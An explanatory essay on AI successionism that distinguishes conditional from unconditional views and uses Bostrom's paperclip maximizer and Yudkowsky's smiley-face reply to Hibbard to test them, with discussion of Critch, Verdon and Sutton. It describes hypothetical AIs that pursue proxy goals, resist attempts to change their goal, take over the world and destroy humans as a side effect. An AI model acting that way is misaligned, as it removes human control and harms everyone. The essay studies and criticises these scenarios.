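# Conditional and unconditional AI successionism and the paperclip argument

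## What is AI successionism, and where do the paperclips and smiley faces come from?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans, either as the beings who steer the future or as the beings whose lives give it value. Some supporters picture a gentle handover, like parents leaving a business to their children. Others would accept human extinction if what came afterwards were impressive enough.

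The usual objection to AI successionism is a story in which a machine far more capable than any person has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and turns all the matter it can reach into them. If being more capable were enough to deserve the world, this machine would deserve it, which seems absurd. In a companion story, the galaxy ends up full of tiny molecular smiley faces. Both stories are years older than the word "successionism" and were originally meant to challenge a different idea, that a very intelligent machine would turn out wise or kind without anyone having to make it so.

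### The word and the people it describes

The attitude is older than the term "successionism." In 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In October 2024 Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked on the problem of controlling AI since 2012, offered "successionism" for lack of a better term in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). He defined it as "the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity." A successionist in his sense foresees that the new species will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepts it. Other writers have since used the word more loosely, for anyone who would welcome AI as humanity's heir, whenever that happens.

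Critch put the chance that humans lose control of one of the first very general AI systems, and die as a result, at about 35 percent. He gave a further 50 percent to a slower, economic process in which companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need in order to build more machines. Health care, farming and education, which serve people but not machines, wither. For this to happen, he thought, between 1 and 10 percent of humans would have to go along with it willingly, gaining power until they too were dead. He also guessed that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. That guess is one well-connected person's impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey result.

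He listed six attitudes that can lead a person there:

- egoism or tribalism, in which one's own goals simply matter more than humanity;
- shortsightedness;
- misanthropy;
- a transhumanism willing to sacrifice humanity to reach the next stage;
- romantic attachment to an AI;
- the feeling that AI systems are humanity's children.

Some of the people on this list don't need to think the machines are any good. An egoist or a shortsighted executive can help bring about the succession without believing that, and a misanthrope may care only that humans go. People with the other three attitudes see something in the successor, or in the future it brings, that makes up for the loss. The paperclip story is a problem for them because it describes a successor that makes up for nothing, but it doesn't trouble the egoist. Critch also noticed that successionist developers can work together without telling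 one another which kind they are, so people with incompatible reasons can end up building the same system.

The subject had reached general readers by 2026, when Vox published Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. Samuel had attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences the previous September. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a post-human intelligence good enough that we would welcome it inheriting the future. The audience included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

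Samuel calls the view highly influential. The guest list gives that some support, though people who accept an invitation to a symposium on worthy successors are a selected group, and not all of them accepted the label. Some were transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings and keep some version of humanity going, and others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. Vox later covered the movement in an episode of its podcast *The Gray Area*, in which Samuel discussed its debts to older religious ideas of salvation.

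### Who steers, and whose experience counts

Successionism covers two claims that people often confuse. Control successionism is the claim that human decisions and judgments should not steer the future. In a mild form, it might mean only that unbribable AI officials take over some government work. In a strong form, it means that humans should leave large questions, or even decisions about their own lives, to AI systems acting autonomously.

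Experiential successionism concerns who exists to have a life. On a common view, our universe has value because it contains creatures who feel things that are good or bad for them. Experiential successionists hold that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or other organic life, could also have moral worth and could be better than a human one.

A person can hold either claim without the other. Suppose a wise AI administration runs the world and ten billion people live long and happy lives under it. Machines are in control, but the experiences that matter are still ours. Or suppose a human parliament votes to give the solar system to digital minds and lets its own population dwindle to nothing. Humans stay in control until they die out, and then no humans are left for things to go well or badly for. In the paperclip universe, the machine takes complete control, and no one succeeds us as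 the beings who have experiences.

The distinction helps with a dispute that broke out in the AI industry in late 2026 over "handoverism", the idea of letting AI systems take charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a big laboratory. He told her that permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it was better than everybody dying. He was resigned to humans losing control, but he wanted them to live and did not say that machines deserve to rule.

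Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that in November the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, said some Anthropic employees think humans will and should hand over authority safely. Anthropic disputed the portrayal and pointed to its training of Claude, its AI system, to preserve human control. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks most companies and their leaders know that a handover is deeply unwanted, and that they have no better plan. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the only alternative he considers no more doomed is not building superintelligent AI. Hardly anyone in this dispute is defending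 experiential successionism, so calling them all successionists without saying which kind would misdescribe most of them.

### Any successor, or only some

Successionists also differ over what makes an AI an acceptable successor. Unconditional successionism is the view that being more capable than humans is enough, whatever the AI wants or feels. Conditional successionism is the view that an AI is acceptable only if it meets a stated standard, such as being conscious or having worthwhile aims.

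It can be hard to tell from a slogan whether someone holds conditional or unconditional successionism. "Superior" might mean better at getting things done or morally better. Both senses appear in Samuel's account, where the successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors, while the physicist Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist, professes faith in the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems. Someone who moves between the two senses can sound unconditional in one sentence and conditional in the next.

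In the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) accuses successionists of exploiting a similar gap. They often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, then assume the much bolder claim that the forms we are likely to get if nobody intervenes are good. A conditional successionist can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. An unconditional successionist has less room to do this, since nearly any AI that managed to take over from us would have shown itself more capable. Most of the essay is about why successionism, which Kulveit considers false and dangerous, spreads, especially among people who build AI and would like to feel good about it. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologize your opponents before answering their arguments, which seems fair, but the argument in the appendix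 does not depend on anyone's psychology.

### Bostrom's paperclips

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the paperclip AI in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, meaning machines whose general intellectual abilities far exceed those of humans. Bostrom expected superintelligence to be the most important invention ever made and to speed up progress in every field of science and technology. He used the paperclip maximizer as an example of how such a machine could have a completely arbitrary purpose. It "starts transforming first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

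No step in this process requires malice. In the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a machine of roughly human intelligence picks up paperclips, earns money to buy more, and starts manufacturing them, as a very keen collector might. Then it works on its own intelligence because a smarter machine will end up with more paperclips, not because it values intelligence for its own sake. As it grows more powerful, it uses up resources that humans need to live, and so destroys us as a side effect. It also resists any attempt to divert it from its goal, as Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* points out, since a version of itself that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.

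The paperclip example describes an arbitrarily capable agent whose goal has no connection to anything we value. Paperclips suit the example because they are harmless and dull. They are useful only to people with papers to hold together, and the machine has eliminated both the people and the papers, so its paperclips are of no use to anyone.

The paperclip example relies on a general claim that Bostrom (2012) later named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom attached some caveats and argued for the thesis only briefly, and philosophers still dispute it. His second thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and the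 preservation of their goals. This explains why a machine that wants only paperclips would try to take over the world. The example illustrates both theses but is not evidence for either.

### Hibbard's smiles

The smiley faces come from an argument over a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted to build machines that would care about human happiness. He suggested training fairly simple systems to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. Those machines would find human happiness rewarding and human unhappiness the reverse.

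Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that Hibbard's machine would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. His reasoning goes roughly like this. The designers train a recognizer on examples of happy people, and the powerful machine tries to increase the recognizer's output. During training, all the smiles belong to human beings. Much later, the machine can rearrange matter atom by atom, and it looks for whatever gets the strongest response from the recognizer with the fewest resources. Human beings are large, slow to produce and often unhappy. Microscopic patterns with the right curve take few resources to make, and the machine can fit an enormous number of them into a space the size of one person. The training examples didn't rule out such patterns because nobody had thought to include one.

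Hibbard objected indignantly, in a reply that Yudkowsky quoted in a 2008 essay. Hibbard wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be possible to build recognizers more accurate than he or Yudkowsky, and these will not mistake a molecular picture for a smiling person. He thought it unfair to assume an implementation so poor that it could not "make discriminations that are trivial to current humans." He added that the example showed a "preference for drama over reason."

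Hibbard is surely right that a superintelligent machine could tell a smiley face from a person, but Yudkowsky's objection still holds because it concerns the machine's goals. The machine may recognize that the patterns are not people and make them anyway, if they satisfy the recognizer that fixes its values. A better recognizer would help, but we would need a standard for judging it better. People easily dismiss the molecular faces because they care about happiness and treat a smile as a sign of it. Yudkowsky's point was that our categories are much more complicated than they seem to us, and a set of labeled examples conveys only a little of that complexity. A recognizer that rejected every molecular picture might still give the highest score to a living person whose face someone had paralyzed into a grin. Adding voices and body language to the training, as Hibbard proposed, would fix that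 case but leave others. He needed to show that training could eventually cover them all, and his reply does not attempt this.

The smiley-face AI therefore shows a different fault from Bostrom's machine. Its designers chose a proxy that really does go along with what they cared about, and the machine kept pursuing it to the letter after the two no longer went together. Anyone who says that AI may inherit the world so long as we first give it good values has to address this case, because its designers tried to do that.

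### What "paperclips" came to mean

In Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip example, the builders may have trained an AI toward something sensible, but training leaves it with an internal goal that nobody chose. The thing that best satisfies this goal turns out to be a worthless pattern, perhaps a molecular squiggle that happens to be shaped like a paperclip. "Paperclips" stands for any such pattern. Many readers took the story to be about a factory machine that obeys a manager's order for paperclips too well, but Yudkowsky has since said that this was not the lesson he intended.

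Under this wider meaning, the thought experiment doesn't require a company to build a machine to maximize paperclips, so it doesn't matter that no sane company would. The wider meaning also makes Bostrom's example more like the smiley faces in the disagreement with Hibbard, since in both the trouble can start with well-meant training. The smiley faces at least look like something we wanted, though, while a squiggle resembles nothing we care about.

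Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. On most views, a dog is a moral patient and a stapler is not. Paperclips and molecular smiley faces are not sentient, and in the standard paperclip scenario nothing else in the universe is either, including the machine. Real AI systems may be harder to classify. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, has a section on how to assess whether, and in what circumstances, an AI has moral status.

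Whether an AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it is aligned. An unaligned AI is one whose goals its makers, or humanity at large, would not endorse. The paperclip maker and the smiley-face maker both fit this definition, but knowing their goals does not tell us whether they are conscious.

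## How does the paperclip argument against successionism work?

Critics of successionism often tell the paperclip story and leave the listener to draw the conclusion. Written out as an argument, it looks like this:

1. Any AI more capable than humans is an acceptable successor.
2. A paperclip maximizer could be more capable than humans.
3. A paperclip universe is not an acceptable outcome.

Therefore premise 1 is false.

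Premise 1 is unconditional successionism. The critic doesn't believe it, but assumes it in order to refute it by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it. Philosophers call this a reductio. If premise 1 is true, a paperclip maximizer more capable than any of us is an acceptable successor. But if it inherits the world, it will turn the world into paperclips, so anyone who accepts the machine has accepted the paperclip universe, which premise 3 rules out. The three premises can't all be true, so a person who believes 2 and 3 has to give up 1.

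The argument's conclusion follows from its premises only if we add two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that premise 1 covers machines nobody has built, which is needed because premise 2 is only that a capable paperclip maximizer could exist. The second is that accepting a successor means accepting the future it would bring about. People sometimes accept a winner without accepting what the winner does, as when a voter agrees that a party she loathes won an election fairly. A successionist might accept the paperclip maximizer in the same way, but he would then be defending its right to take over and no longer claiming that the result is good.

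### The stronger neighbor

In a hypothetical small country whose neighbor has a much better army, a newspaper columnist writes that any stronger government deserves to rule. A reader objects that a stronger government might plan to work the whole population to death in its mines, and such a government would not deserve to rule. The reader doesn't have to show that the neighbor has such a plan, because one possible exception is enough to refute a claim about any stronger government.

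The columnist can reply in four ways. He can say the mines would be fine, because the stronger government chose them. He can say that such a cruel government would lose its people's loyalty and could never become strong. He can explain that he meant only stronger governments that also treat people decently. Or he can say he was only observing that stronger governments do end up ruling weaker countries, whether or not they should.

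One of a successionist's four replies to the paperclip argument is to say that a universe of paperclips is acceptable if the machine is more capable than we are. Philosophers call this biting the bullet, which means keeping a claim by accepting the unwelcome conclusion that follows from it. This involves no logical mistake, but it will lead most people who were considering successionism to stop considering it.

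Another reply is to deny premise 2 and say that a machine that clever would want something better than paperclips. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects several such arguments, including that any real intelligence would value novelty, that it would need a sense of beauty, and that cheating would ruin its reputation with trading partners.

Or a successionist can require a successor to be more capable than we are and also, say, conscious or kind. The paperclip maximizer fails that standard, so the story no longer counts against the view. But this reply gives up premise 1, so the critic's argument has succeeded, though only against successionists who believed premise 1 to begin with.

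The last reply is to deny that "will inherit" implies "should inherit." A successionist who replies this way says he was only predicting that more capable machines will replace us, just as stronger armies have beaten weaker ones. The paperclip argument can't refute him, because he never asserted premise 1. But then he can't use his prediction as a reason to welcome the machines.

The paperclip argument does not count against conditional successionists, who accept only successors of a certain kind. A critic who wants to show that humans should not give way to any AI, however wise or happy, needs a different argument.

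### Good, beyond complaint, or inevitable

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as some combination of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable." For the paperclip argument, it is more useful to distinguish three claims: that replacement by a more capable AI would be good, that humans have no standing to object to it, and that it will happen anyway. People who sound like unconditional successionists may be making any of these claims, and they often make more than one in the same conversation. Only the first claim is about value, and the paperclip argument directly challenges it. If being more capable were enough to make replacement good, replacement by a paperclip maximizer would be good.

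The claim about standing is harder to answer. Someone who makes it may agree that a paperclip universe would be terrible, but argue that we drove other species off their land when it suited us and can't complain when something stronger does the same to us. Larry Page's charge of speciesism against Musk is related, since it treats a preference for our own species as a prejudice. The paperclip story doesn't directly contradict any of this, because an outcome can be terrible even if the people who suffer it have forfeited the right to protest.

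In the paperclip argument, humans and others have reason to object to the machine. It takes the matter that whales are made of, and matter that future minds, including better AIs, might have used. An objection on their behalf doesn't depend on privileging humans, so a charge of speciesism doesn't answer it. Someone who says that humans have no standing to object would have to say that nobody else does either, which is much harder to believe.

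The other problem is with the idea that strength gives a right to rule. Humans still decide whether to build such a machine. If power gave its holders the right to do as they liked, we would have the right to refuse to build a successor for as long as we held power. Under the no-standing view, we should give way only after we had already lost.

The paperclip argument doesn't refute the claim that AI succession is inevitable. If a paperclip maximizer were certain to come, we would have reason to dread it, but the forecast would still be correct. Everyone alive today will die, and hardly anyone concludes that death is therefore good or that medicine is a waste of effort. Even if machines of some sort are bound to replace us, it doesn't follow that a paperclip maximizer must, and we would still have reason to care which machine does, just as a small country certain to fall to one of two neighbors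 would care a great deal which one it was.

Before bringing up paperclips, a critic should find out whether the other person is claiming that replacement would be good or only that it will happen. Otherwise, a successionist who has called replacement good can retreat to saying only that it will happen, then call it good again once the subject has changed.

### Must the paperclip maximizer be likely?

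A common objection to the paperclip story is that nobody will build a paperclip maximizer. Whether this matters depends on how premise 1 is stated.

"Everyone in this room is a vegetarian" is a claim about the people who happen to be there, and it can be true even if a butcher could have walked in. But the possibility of a butcher walking in refutes the claim that being in the room is enough to make someone a vegetarian, even if none ever does. Unconditional successionism resembles this second claim, because if capability is enough by itself, it must be enough in strange cases too.

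Against this claim, premise 2 requires only that a machine could be more capable than humans and still have paperclips as its only goal. The critic doesn't have to know how to build such a machine, expect that anyone will, or give a probability. So a successionist who denies premise 2 has to say that great capability and a worthless goal cannot go together at all, which means rejecting the orthogonality thesis outright. Saying that such a machine would never exist is not enough.

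Many people who defend succession would rather defend a more modest claim, that any AI we are *likely* to build would be an acceptable successor. The mere possibility of a paperclip maximizer doesn't refute this claim. A critic would have to show that worthless outcomes are likely, which takes evidence about how companies train AI systems and what goals those systems end up with.

A reply to Yudkowsky published by Econlib (2016), in a dispute over whether AI is dangerous at all, draws the same distinction. Yudkowsky had relied on the premise that AIs are not automatically nice. The reply calls this a "flimsy reason to worry," since no creature or species, including humanity, is automatically nice. Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow only if AIs had a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. The reply finds that plausible, but only because many governments will make un-nice AIs on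 purpose, and considers this no scarier than the un-nice governments we already have.

The demand for a stronger premise is fair, but the comparison with governments is less convincing when applied to succession. People have outlived many terrible governments, but in a paperclip universe nobody is left to overthrow the AI, and the matter that future generations needed has already been turned into paperclips.

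The better a successor's future could be compared with a human one, the higher the chance of a worthless outcome has to be before handing over the world becomes the worse choice. Suppose a future steered by humans is worth 10 units, a future with an excellent successor is worth 100, and a paperclip universe is worth nothing. If the chance of paperclips is *p*, handing over is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 10 until *p* reaches 90 percent. If the excellent successor's future is worth only 12 units, handing over is the worse choice once *p* exceeds one in six.

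The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If a few decades of work could cut the chance of paperclips from 80 percent to 20 percent, a handover then would be worth 80 units on average, compared with 20 for a handover today. So even someone who thinks very highly of the possible successors has good reason not to hurry, as long as waiting is not too risky. Someone who thinks it is wrong to stake everyone's life on an average, however large, will reject the whole calculation.

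When the critic moves from what is conceivable to what is likely, the outcome under discussion changes as well as its probability. *Being nicer than Clippy* notes that the machines in Yudkowsky's stories tend to fill the universe with a single optimized pattern, but the underlying worry also covers other goals, such as "cure cancer" or a messy mixture left over from training. The paperclip maximizer has a simple goal because the person who imagined it chose one, whereas a real AI with a messy goal might produce a future that is mostly worthless, partly good, or too strange for us to judge.

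That makes premise 3 less certain in the likely version of the argument. Nearly everybody agrees that a universe of paperclips is a waste, but fewer people would be sure that a universe full of odd machines doing things we don't understand is one too. The critic would have to argue for that separately.

### What is wrong with a paperclip universe?

Premise 3 is that the paperclip universe is not an acceptable outcome, but it leaves the reason open. The critic might mean that it is bad, worthless, or worse than what we would otherwise have had.

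The critic doesn't need to claim that a paperclip universe would be bad, and that claim may not be true. If things can go well or badly only for beings with experiences, nothing in a finished paperclip universe is good or bad, just as nothing on the Moon was before anyone had been there. Killing humans to create it would certainly be bad, and is reason enough to oppose a machine that takes over by force. But a successionist can remove the killing from the scenario. Suppose that humans gradually stop having children for their own reasons, and the machine waits until the last one has died of old age. The machine then kills no one, but the paperclips are still worth no more than they were before.

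The paperclip universe contains nothing good, so it is a counterexample to the claim that replacement by any more capable AI would be good. But being worthless doesn't quite make the outcome unacceptable. If the only alternative were an eternity of torture for everyone, an empty universe would be better.

Premise 3 requires the paperclip universe to be worse than the alternative. The critic can defend this by saying that the paperclip universe is worth nothing and that the future we would otherwise have is worth something. That future doesn't have to be human. A conditional successionist may have a low opinion of humanity's prospects and compare the paperclips with the far better successors that could have used the same matter. She will accept premise 3 as readily as someone who wants humans to go on forever.

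A few people will reject premise 3. A pessimist, for example, may welcome the paperclip maximizer because he believes life contains so much more misery than joy that an empty universe would be an improvement. His view gives little support to unconditional successionism, because his reason has nothing to do with the machine's abilities, and he would equally welcome a large enough asteroid. He would also be horrified by an equally capable machine that filled the universe with suffering, so the critic can make the same argument using that machine instead.

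Another dissenter thinks that intelligence or complexity has value even if nobody experiences anything. She might say that the machine's extraordinary engineering counts for something, even though it only makes paperclips. To persuade her, the critic would have to argue that value depends on experience, or at least that such engineering does not make up for what was lost.

Words like "doom" blur these distinctions. *Varieties of Doom* gives no public probability of doom until it has separated seven layers of it, which it treats as morally distinct. The outermost is only a feeling that one's social world is ending. A person can have that feeling and still expect the future as a whole to turn out well. A critic who says that uncontrolled AI leads to doom has therefore not yet supplied premise 3.

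### Would you withdraw your support?

Two people who say they welcome whatever AI comes after us can mean different things. One thinks it is enough for the AI to be more capable. The other welcomes more capable AIs because she expects them to be wise and generous. She treats capability only as a sign of those qualities, so she is a conditional successionist who is optimistic that AIs will meet her condition, even if she never states it.

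Disputes about AI often miss the difference between conditional and unconditional successionism. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, on two movements popular in the AI industry, effective altruism and effective accelerationism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI, while effective accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. Shear said that they are mostly the same people and that "their only difference is a value judgment" about whether humanity getting wiped out is a problem. His description leaves out a third possible view, that the end of humanity would be no great loss if wonderful minds came after us, but that a universe of paperclips would be appalling.

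In late 2023 Yudkowsky came close to Shear's diagnosis when people suggested that he debate Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who helped start effective accelerationism. Yudkowsky said he could in theory, but that he and Verdon seemed to expect the same actions to lead to the same outcome, which one of them thought was terrible and the other thought was good. He also wrote out, in the first person, a position that would have made the dispute partly factual.

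The speaker in Yudkowsky's statement predicts that AIs built on almost any design will "care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves." He expects them to take the trouble to experience the universe consciously, and with wonder. They will let any human who asks become their equal, without forcing this on anyone else, and they will forbid slavery and anything worse wherever they govern. The speaker says that all this is a knowable truth about the physical world and doesn't rest on faith. He calls it a crux of his position and says he would "back off" if convinced that it was false.

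We can use that last commitment as a test by asking the speaker whether he would withdraw his support if he learned that the successors would not care about other minds. If he would, he is a conditional successionist, however confident he is about how things will turn out. If he wouldn't, his support doesn't depend on the successors' kindness, even if he often talks about it. In the small country, the equivalent question is whether the columnist would still want the neighbor to rule if he found out about the mines.

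The manifesto of effective accelerationism, for example, tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning ones without consciousness, because conscious ones will outcompete them. This doesn't show whether the manifesto's writers would accept a universe of zombies if the prediction turned out to be wrong, so one would have to ask them.

Some people will refuse to answer the question because they think intelligence and goodness *necessarily* go together, which would make a brilliant machine with no concern for others a contradiction in terms. They can still answer it by supposing that they are wrong, just as a mathematician who is sure of a theorem can say what she would do if someone found a mistake in the proof. People who have thought hard about the nature of goodness have certainly made mistakes before.

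Withdrawing help is also different from withdrawing approval. A developer might stop work on a paperclip maximizer because he doesn't want to die, yet still believe it would have been an acceptable successor. An egoist of the kind Critch described might keep building it for the money even though he thinks the result would be dreadful. The test should therefore be whether the speaker would approve of the succession, since self-interest may affect what he would do about it.

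The prediction must also be open to evidence. Someone may say he would change his mind if he were convinced that an AI doesn't care, but let nothing convince him, perhaps by treating every sign of indifference in a machine as proof that it isn't clever enough yet. He calls himself a conditional successionist, but his condition will never stop him from supporting anything. It helps to ask him in advance what an AI would have to do to convince him that it doesn't care.

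A successionist's support may depend on something other than whether the successors would care about other minds. Someone who wants the future to contain joy, for example, might support successors who cared only about themselves, so long as they were happy, but not successors who felt nothing. Yudkowsky's statement allows for this, since its speaker also predicts that the AIs will be conscious and makes that part of the crux. So before calling anyone unconditional, one has to ask about what the successors would feel as well as what they would want.

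## Do people who welcome any more capable successor accept the paperclip universe?

In the 2026 *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Liron Shapira asked a writer who goes by Lumpenspace whether he saw a lot of value in a universe tiled with tiny paperclips. Lumpenspace replied, "Of course I don't, but that outcome will not happen."

Two better-known advocates of machine successors, Guillaume Verdon and Richard Sutton, have each talked at length about what comes after humanity with an interviewer who didn't bring up paperclips. Some of their reasons for welcoming a successor would still apply as much to a paperclip maximizer as to a wise and happy successor.

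### Growth and free energy

Verdon, the effective accelerationist, begins with free energy, which is energy that can still do work. A charged battery has free energy. Once it has run down, the energy still exists as faint warmth spread through the room, but nobody can use it. Living things stay alive by finding free energy and turning it into heat.

Guillaume Verdon told Lex Fridman in an interview that arrangements of matter are exponentially more likely if they are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat, and that people are far better at this than a rock of the same mass. He concludes that the universe favors growth and that the future will probably be grander than the present.

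Exponentials like this one come from established physics. According to the Crooks fluctuation theorem, a small system is e^σ times as likely to go through a process forwards as backwards, where σ is the entropy (roughly, the disorder) that the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the ratio is about 22,000. For a breaking egg, σ is astronomically large, so broken eggs don't reassemble.

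However, the theorem compares a process with its own reversal, while Verdon wants to compare two different futures. A civilization that uses a great deal of energy is very unlikely to run backwards, but so is one that uses a modest amount. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two we should expect, because that depends on what people do next and what they can reach from where they are.

Verdon argues separately that growth is good as well as likely. In mid-2026 he told Steve Hsu, a physicist who was recording interviews for a documentary, that free energy capture is the best measure of a civilization's progress. He was arguing against people who want to maximize pleasure and minimize suffering, which he thinks would lead us to slot machines, drugs and virtual reality headsets. He sees pain as a signal that we may be about to die, and therefore as a noisy estimate of whether we will persist.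 He thinks we should measure persistence directly, in units that physics already has. When people ask why he is trying to maximize suffering, he asks them what suffering is, since it isn't an objective quantity in physics.

Pain probably evolved as a warning, but that doesn't mean it matters only as a warning. A migraine rarely kills anyone, so on Verdon's account it is mostly a false alarm. People with migraines still want the pain to stop after a doctor has told them they are in no danger.

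Hsu suggested picturing Verdon's measure as what aliens would find if they searched our part of the galaxy for anything that isn't just a natural process. If they came today, they would find some cities, some satellites and a probe or two that have left the solar system. If they came much later, they might find a civilization that captures half the energy of its sun and is starting on the next star. Verdon agreed that this was a fair account of what effective accelerationists want.

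Suppose a paperclip maximizer has taken over by the time the aliens come back. It would try to capture the energy of the sun, and then of the next star, to make paperclips. The aliens would find vastly more captured energy than they would today, and they would be impressed if that was all they measured. If growth is the only measure of good, the paperclip maximizer is a good successor, at least until it runs out of matter and stops growing.

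It is less clear how Verdon's measure would apply after that. Verdon treats persisting and capturing energy as more or less the same thing, because a living thing has to keep finding food to stay alive. Finished paperclips capture no energy but last for an extremely long time. He could object that a finished paperclip universe has stopped growing, but that objection would not apply to the billions of years the machine spent converting planets.

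Near the end of the interview Verdon gave a different measure. He called more intelligence for civilization "the ultimate good", and said it comes from multiplying the power we use by the intelligence we get per watt. Suppose two civilizations each capture 100 units of power, but one uses 80 units for thinking and the other uses 1 for thinking and 99 for bending wire. The first has 80 times as much intelligence, assuming they think equally efficiently. A paperclip maximizer would think only as much as its paperclips required, so Verdon could reject it by the intelligence measure while approving of it by the energy measure, and Hsu didn't ask him to choose between them.

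Verdon thinks humans can stay as they are and die out, change their genes quickly, or merge with machines, and that there will also be machines with no remaining connection to us. He expects all of these to happen and said he was "at peace with all these paths" because nobody can stop them. This doesn't show that he would welcome any successor, since people often make peace with things they don't think are good. He hopes for a partnership in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other. He also wants to avoid unnecessary suffering, which is odd if suffering isn't an objective quantity.

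Verdon says he would rather die than allow a future in which a world government takes over the leading laboratories and uses a single, very powerful AI to manipulate everybody. He objects that democracy would become an illusion and that progress would stall. To prevent this, he wants many people and companies to have powerful AI, so that nobody can dominate the rest. That might also make it harder for a paperclip maximizer to take over. But his main fear is that some people will rule others through a machine, which could not happen in a paperclip universe because no people would be left.

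### "Accelerate or die"

Verdon also gives people a selfish reason to welcome AI. He says those who build and adopt new technology will pass on their genes and ideas, while those who retreat to a bunker will fade out. This argument is aimed at people who want something of theirs to last.

Verdon describes what lasts as mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. If our descendants resemble us, someone who studied them would learn something about us. Verdon grants that we lose this connection if we change too quickly, and the paperclip universe is the extreme case. Someone who studied it would learn very little about the engineers who built the machine. So an accelerationist who follows Verdon's advice has a reason to care which successor he helps to build, since the wrong one would preserve no more of him than of the man in the bunker.

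Connor Leahy, one of the best-known people warning that AI could destroy humanity, debated Verdon for three hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). According to a viewer's notes, *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Leahy argued about 50 minutes in that if you care about growth, you can't care about anything else. The viewer thought this was a blatant slippery slope that treated Verdon's view as an extreme parody.

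Whether Leahy was being unfair depends on whether Verdon values only growth or other things as well. Someone who also values other things can sometimes give up growth for them, but someone who values only growth never can, just as a city planner who cares only about traffic has to cut down every tree that slows it.

Verdon briefly conceded in the debate that he values things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. This answers Leahy's objection and lets Verdon reject the paperclip maximizer. But it also means that being good at growth isn't enough to make a successor acceptable. Verdon would then be a conditional successionist, and he would still have to say what else a successor needs.

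He also agreed, eventually, that banning some technologies might be right. One example they discussed was a device that sets off the collapse of a false vacuum, which would destroy everything if the universe turned out to be less stable than it seems. Someone who values only growth has an easy reason to ban this device, because it would end all growth. He would find it harder to explain what was wrong with a paperclip maximizer, which would keep growing as long as there was matter to use.

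### A new stage of the universe

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards. In September 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him about succession, and he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
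2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans who have used AI to augment themselves.

The first step helps explain why nobody will halt the research described in the next two. A single world authority might decide to stop, but many rival governments and companies probably won't all stop together. The fourth step is doubtful when differences in intelligence are small, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it, but more plausible when the difference is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

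Sutton doesn't think the four steps show that succession will be good, since he told Patel that some of the possible outcomes are good and some are bad. The argument doesn't commit him to welcoming a paperclip maximizer.

He has other reasons for encouraging people to think positively about succession. People have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and working out how intelligence works would be a great success. He also invites us to see succession from the universe's viewpoint instead of the human one. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, so parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Now we are starting to design intelligent things that we do understand. They will design others, and they can change at a different speed and in different ways from living things.

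Sutton counts this change as one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of our part in it. In *The future of AI*, where he writes about one of his talks, he says we should embrace the change with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

A later stage of the universe is not always better. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually, and the cold and dark that follow will be a new stage too. The paperclip universe also fits Sutton's description of the coming stage rather well, since a machine would have designed almost everything in it.

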